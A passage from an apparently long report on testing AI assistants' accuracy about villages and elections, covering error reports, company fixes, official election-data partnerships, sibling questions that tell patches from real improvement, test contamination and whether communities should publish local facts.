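| Evidence | A dated photograph of the notice on the door, and the clinic manager's confirmation |
| Likely source | A business directory that still lists the clinic's 2019 hours |
| Likely harm | A parent could drive a sick child to a closed clinic and reach the hospital in Haldane an hour late |

Evidence matters in an error report because companies also receive false corrections. Someone could falsely report that a rival's café has closed, and photographs are easy to fake, so the report should name a person or office that can confirm the fact. If one fault seems to cause many errors, a single report covering all of them is more useful than separate reports because it shows the company the pattern.

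Getting a reply from an AI company may be difficult. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that the policy analyst Isabel Linzer described a sizable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. A village clerk probably has even less access than a state election office. A state library or an association of clerks could collect reports from many villages and send them to the companies together.

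### How companies responded to The Washington Post

Companies respond faster to a national newspaper. Amazon told Schaul and Duncan that it had found the cause of the errors in Alexa's voter guides and had paused the feature. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it learns of them, and ChatGPT's replies to requests for guides appeared to change after the reporters contacted the company. Microsoft said it was looking into the results.

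Pausing the guides stopped Alexa from naming any districts in them, right or wrong. That helps a voter who then uses the state's lookup tool, but it doesn't show that Alexa can now find the right district. An evaluator should therefore record the pause as a withdrawn feature, not a rise in accuracy.

Kevin Cronin's correction of his Burke County page could help every assistant that reads the page. But it wouldn't fix other sites that had copied the error, or a model that had already learned it in training, so an evaluator should retest with search both on and off.

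Amazon had also fixed Alexa's election answers in 2023 after The Washington Post asked about them, as the paper reported in *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen*. A spokeswoman said then that Alexa worked with credible sources during elections, such as Reuters, Ballotpedia and RealClearPolitics. In 2026 the company gave nearly the same list, with the Associated Press in place of Reuters. A company's list of good sources is therefore weak evidence that its assistant's answers are right.

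### Whether official election data reduced errors

Companies have also tried to prevent errors by buying or borrowing better data. Their main partner is Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with state and local officials. Its chief executive, Luis Lozada, says in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that the nonprofit's data feed takes each fact from the jurisdiction responsible for it instead of from whatever is online.

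The partnerships work in different ways. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that sends Claude's users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site. The answer above the banner may still give the wrong deadline, but Anthropic later announced that it would also bring official voting information into Claude's conversations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported on 20 October that the data was live in ChatGPT. According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the nonprofit has worked with Google since 2018, and its information was due to appear in AI Mode and AI Overviews in 2026.

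None of the published results shows whether the data reduced errors. States United ran its second round of tests, which found no errors, before OpenAI announced its partnership in May, so the partnership can't explain ChatGPT's improvement. The June results from de la Fuente and colleagues and the October results from Gardner can't serve as a before-and-after comparison because the two tests used different questions and products. Anthropic's test measured how often Claude searched the web when someone asked about the midterms, which two models did 92% and 95% of the time, but it didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

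Schaul and Duncan correctly conclude that the partnerships "did not prevent significant errors", but this doesn't mean that the partnerships had no effect. The reporters may have collected some of ChatGPT's guides before its integration went live. They also asked about districts and candidates, while OpenAI's description of its integration emphasises registration, deadlines and voting locations. A planned audit, described in Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, may provide better evidence by comparing VoteMate, an assistant that uses Democracy Works data, with leading models. However, VoteMate may differ from those models in more than its data.

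The data may also leave out village elections. Democracy Works (2026) said in announcing the OpenAI partnership that it covers elections "for jurisdictions over 5,000 people". Most incorporated places in the United States are smaller than that. The data would probably still include the county, state and federal races on an Orrin Falls ballot, but not the vote for village trustees.

An evaluator could use this threshold to measure the effect of the data. The test would ask about municipal elections in towns of 4,000 to 5,000 people and in towns of 5,000 to 6,000, which should be about equally well documented. If accuracy jumps at 5,000 only in products that use the data, the data is probably the reason.

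### Telling a patch from a general improvement

A company can correct a reported answer without changing anything else. To detect this, an evaluator keeps some sibling questions (the same question about similar places) private, and asks them before sending the report and again after the company responds.

Suppose a test asks which fire department serves each of 20 villages, and the model always answers with a department that has the village's name. Twelve of the villages actually rely on a neighbouring service, and the evaluator reports those 12 errors. The 40 sibling questions ask about other villages in the state that also rely on a neighbouring service. A further 40 unpublished questions cover other subjects, such as school closures. The table shows how many answers are right before the report, and three possible results afterwards.

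| Questions | Before | After a patch | After a repair to this type of answer | After a general improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 reported, on fire services | 0 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 siblings, on fire services | 4 | 5 | 31 | 22 |
| 40 on other subjects | 16 | 16 | 17 | 27 |

The reported questions alone would make the patch look like the best result, although it helped only 12 villages.

Reported errors also tend to look repaired even when the model hasn't changed. If a model gets each of 100 questions right 30% of the time, it will get about 70 wrong on a first run. If the evaluator reports those 70 and asks them again, about 21 will be right by chance. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing siblings based on how their fire service works, without looking at whether the model got them wrong.

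The test should also include some villages that have their own fire department, because a model that switched to always naming a neighbour would get all 40 siblings right but these villages wrong. Putting the questions to a second company's product that received no report also helps. If its answers improve as well, the cause may be a new web page that both products found.

Small changes in the siblings' scores mean little. Suppose eight of the 40 answers change between rounds, six for the better and two for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Asking the siblings several times before the report shows how much answers vary without any repair. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected near-daily answers from 12 models for about four months,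 combining 573 questions with 22 variations of the prompt. For a village test, one round a week for a month could be enough.

An evaluator who holds back sibling questions knows about some errors and doesn't report them. This is acceptable for errors about fire services, since someone with a fire would call 911 whatever the model had told them, but not for a wrong clinic address or voting deadline. The evaluator should report errors with serious consequences at once, even if that spoils the comparison, and set a date for reporting the rest.

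### How a test goes out of date

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that the public needs continuing checks to understand how AI systems affect politics. Continuing checks on small places are difficult because a local test gets worse each time someone reuses it.

Some answers will go out of date. The test of 40 places has 120 questions about services and officeholders. If a quarter of those answers change each year, only 56% will still be right after two years ($0.75^2 \approx 0.56$), and about 50 entries in the answer key will be wrong. The old key would then penalise models with current information and reward those with old training data. Each answer therefore needs an expiry date, perhaps three months after the last check for clinic hours and the end of the term for an elected clerk. After that date, someone has to recheck the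 answer before it is used for marking. If expired questions were dropped instead, the test would gradually become one about history.

Publication causes a different kind of damage. An assistant with search on could find the published answer key the same day, and later models may train on it. To estimate the effect, the evaluator can compare published questions with unpublished ones of the same kind, using one model trained before publication and one trained after it:

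$$C = (P_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{new}}) - (P_{\text{old}} - U_{\text{old}})$$

Here $P$ is accuracy on the published questions and $U$ is accuracy on the unpublished ones. Suppose the old model scored 50% and 48%, and the new one scores 78% and 60%. The score on published questions rose by 28 percentage points, but only about 12 points of that reflect better knowledge of small places in general, so $C$ is 16 points. With 200 questions in each set, the margin of error on $C$ would be about 13 points if all the answers were independent, so the method would miss a small effect.

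A model may also learn about the tested villages without memorising the questions. A published test draws attention to the villages in it, and a news story or a new local history page could teach models a lot about Orrin Falls but nothing about other villages. The evaluator can check for this by writing new questions about Orrin Falls and about villages that have never been in the test. If the model has improved on the new questions about Orrin Falls but not on the others, it has learned about that village in particular, and its test score no longer represents its accuracy on small places in general.

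### Keeping questions private

Keeping the questions private prevents much of this damage, but the company that runs the model still receives every question the evaluator asks, and some companies train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. The evaluator should opt out where possible and never paste the right answer into a chat.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. One of LocalBench's published examples attributes a question about Glacier National Park to the wrong county, and readers could notice the error only because the example was public. A company that scores badly on a secret test can also reasonably object that the answer key may be wrong.

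As a compromise, the evaluator could rotate the test by publishing five of the 20 matched pairs each year, with their questions, answers and sources, and replacing them with new pairs. Retiring whole places is better than retiring single questions, because a model could learn about a town from the published material and then do better on that town's other questions. The 15 remaining pairs would show the year-to-year trend, and outsiders could check a quarter of the answers. The evaluator would have to write 100 new questions a year, each of which needs a source and perhaps a visit to an archive.

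The evaluator can make the private part of the test easier to trust by publishing how they chose the places and worded the questions, and by letting a university or state library inspect the full answer key. Before the test, they can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing the questions and answers. This is a short code computed from the file, and it would be different if the file changed. When the evaluator releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody altered the questions or answers after seeing the scores, although this doesn't show that the answers were correct.

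### Whether a community should publish what it knows

A community that finds errors about itself can try to correct them by putting more of its knowledge online. Models usually answer well when given the right document, as Coelho and colleagues found with news articles and Chen and colleagues found with lists of restaurants. In both studies the researchers supplied the material, but an assistant has to find it.

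There is less evidence on residents' own knowledge, since Gao and colleagues didn't test the Atlanta stories in this way. They cite earlier work in which some of them turned social media videos about local places into a knowledge graph, a linked set of facts that a model can consult, and they describe its gains on local questions as promising.

The case for publishing is strongest for practical public facts. A village website that lists the clinic's hours, the clerk's name and the date these details were last checked, all in plain text, gives AI assistants a source they can find and also helps residents who never use AI. It would probably improve answers much less when search is off, because models rarely recall facts that appear on only a few pages.

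Villages could also supply facts through a shared channel. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* argues that AI tools need data in a standard form, and that using one supplier saves election offices from building a separate connection to every company. Democracy Works is such a supplier, so it has an interest in this argument. Mistakes in a single channel would also reach every assistant that uses it, and a size limit like the one in Democracy Works' election data could leave out the places with the greatest need.

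The main argument against publishing is that it is hard to undo. A village can take down a page, but it can't easily get the text out of a model that has trained on it. This matters a great deal for the location of a burial ground, a family's account of a crime, or knowledge that a tribe shares only with its members, though it hardly matters for clinic hours. Companies may also profit from the material without giving anything back. But if a community keeps everything private, only outsiders will write about it, and AI assistants will go on repeating what they wrote.

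Gao and colleagues propose a compromise in which a community keeps its stories in its own collection and an assistant retrieves them to answer questions. The assistant would cite the stories it used. Residents could dispute or retire a story through a dashboard, and check the answers that had cited it. This gives a community much more control than publication does, although a company could still keep a copy of any story its model had processed. It also helps only the people who use that assistant, perhaps through the library's website. A visitor who asks ChatGPT about Orrin Falls would get the same answer as before. Someone also has to run the system, which would be hard for a village with a part-time clerk.

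For most villages, it makes sense to publish the practical facts now and let the community decide whether to share stories and collectively held knowledge. A local test could measure how much publishing helps. From 20 villages willing to put up a page of practical facts, the evaluator could choose ten at random to publish immediately and ask the other ten to wait three months. The evaluator would ask assistants the same questions about all 20, with search on, before the first pages appear and again just before the second group publishes. Comparing how much the answers improved in each group would show the effect of the pages. With ten villages in each group, the test could detect only a large effect, but a page that states the answer outright should have one if assistants can find it.
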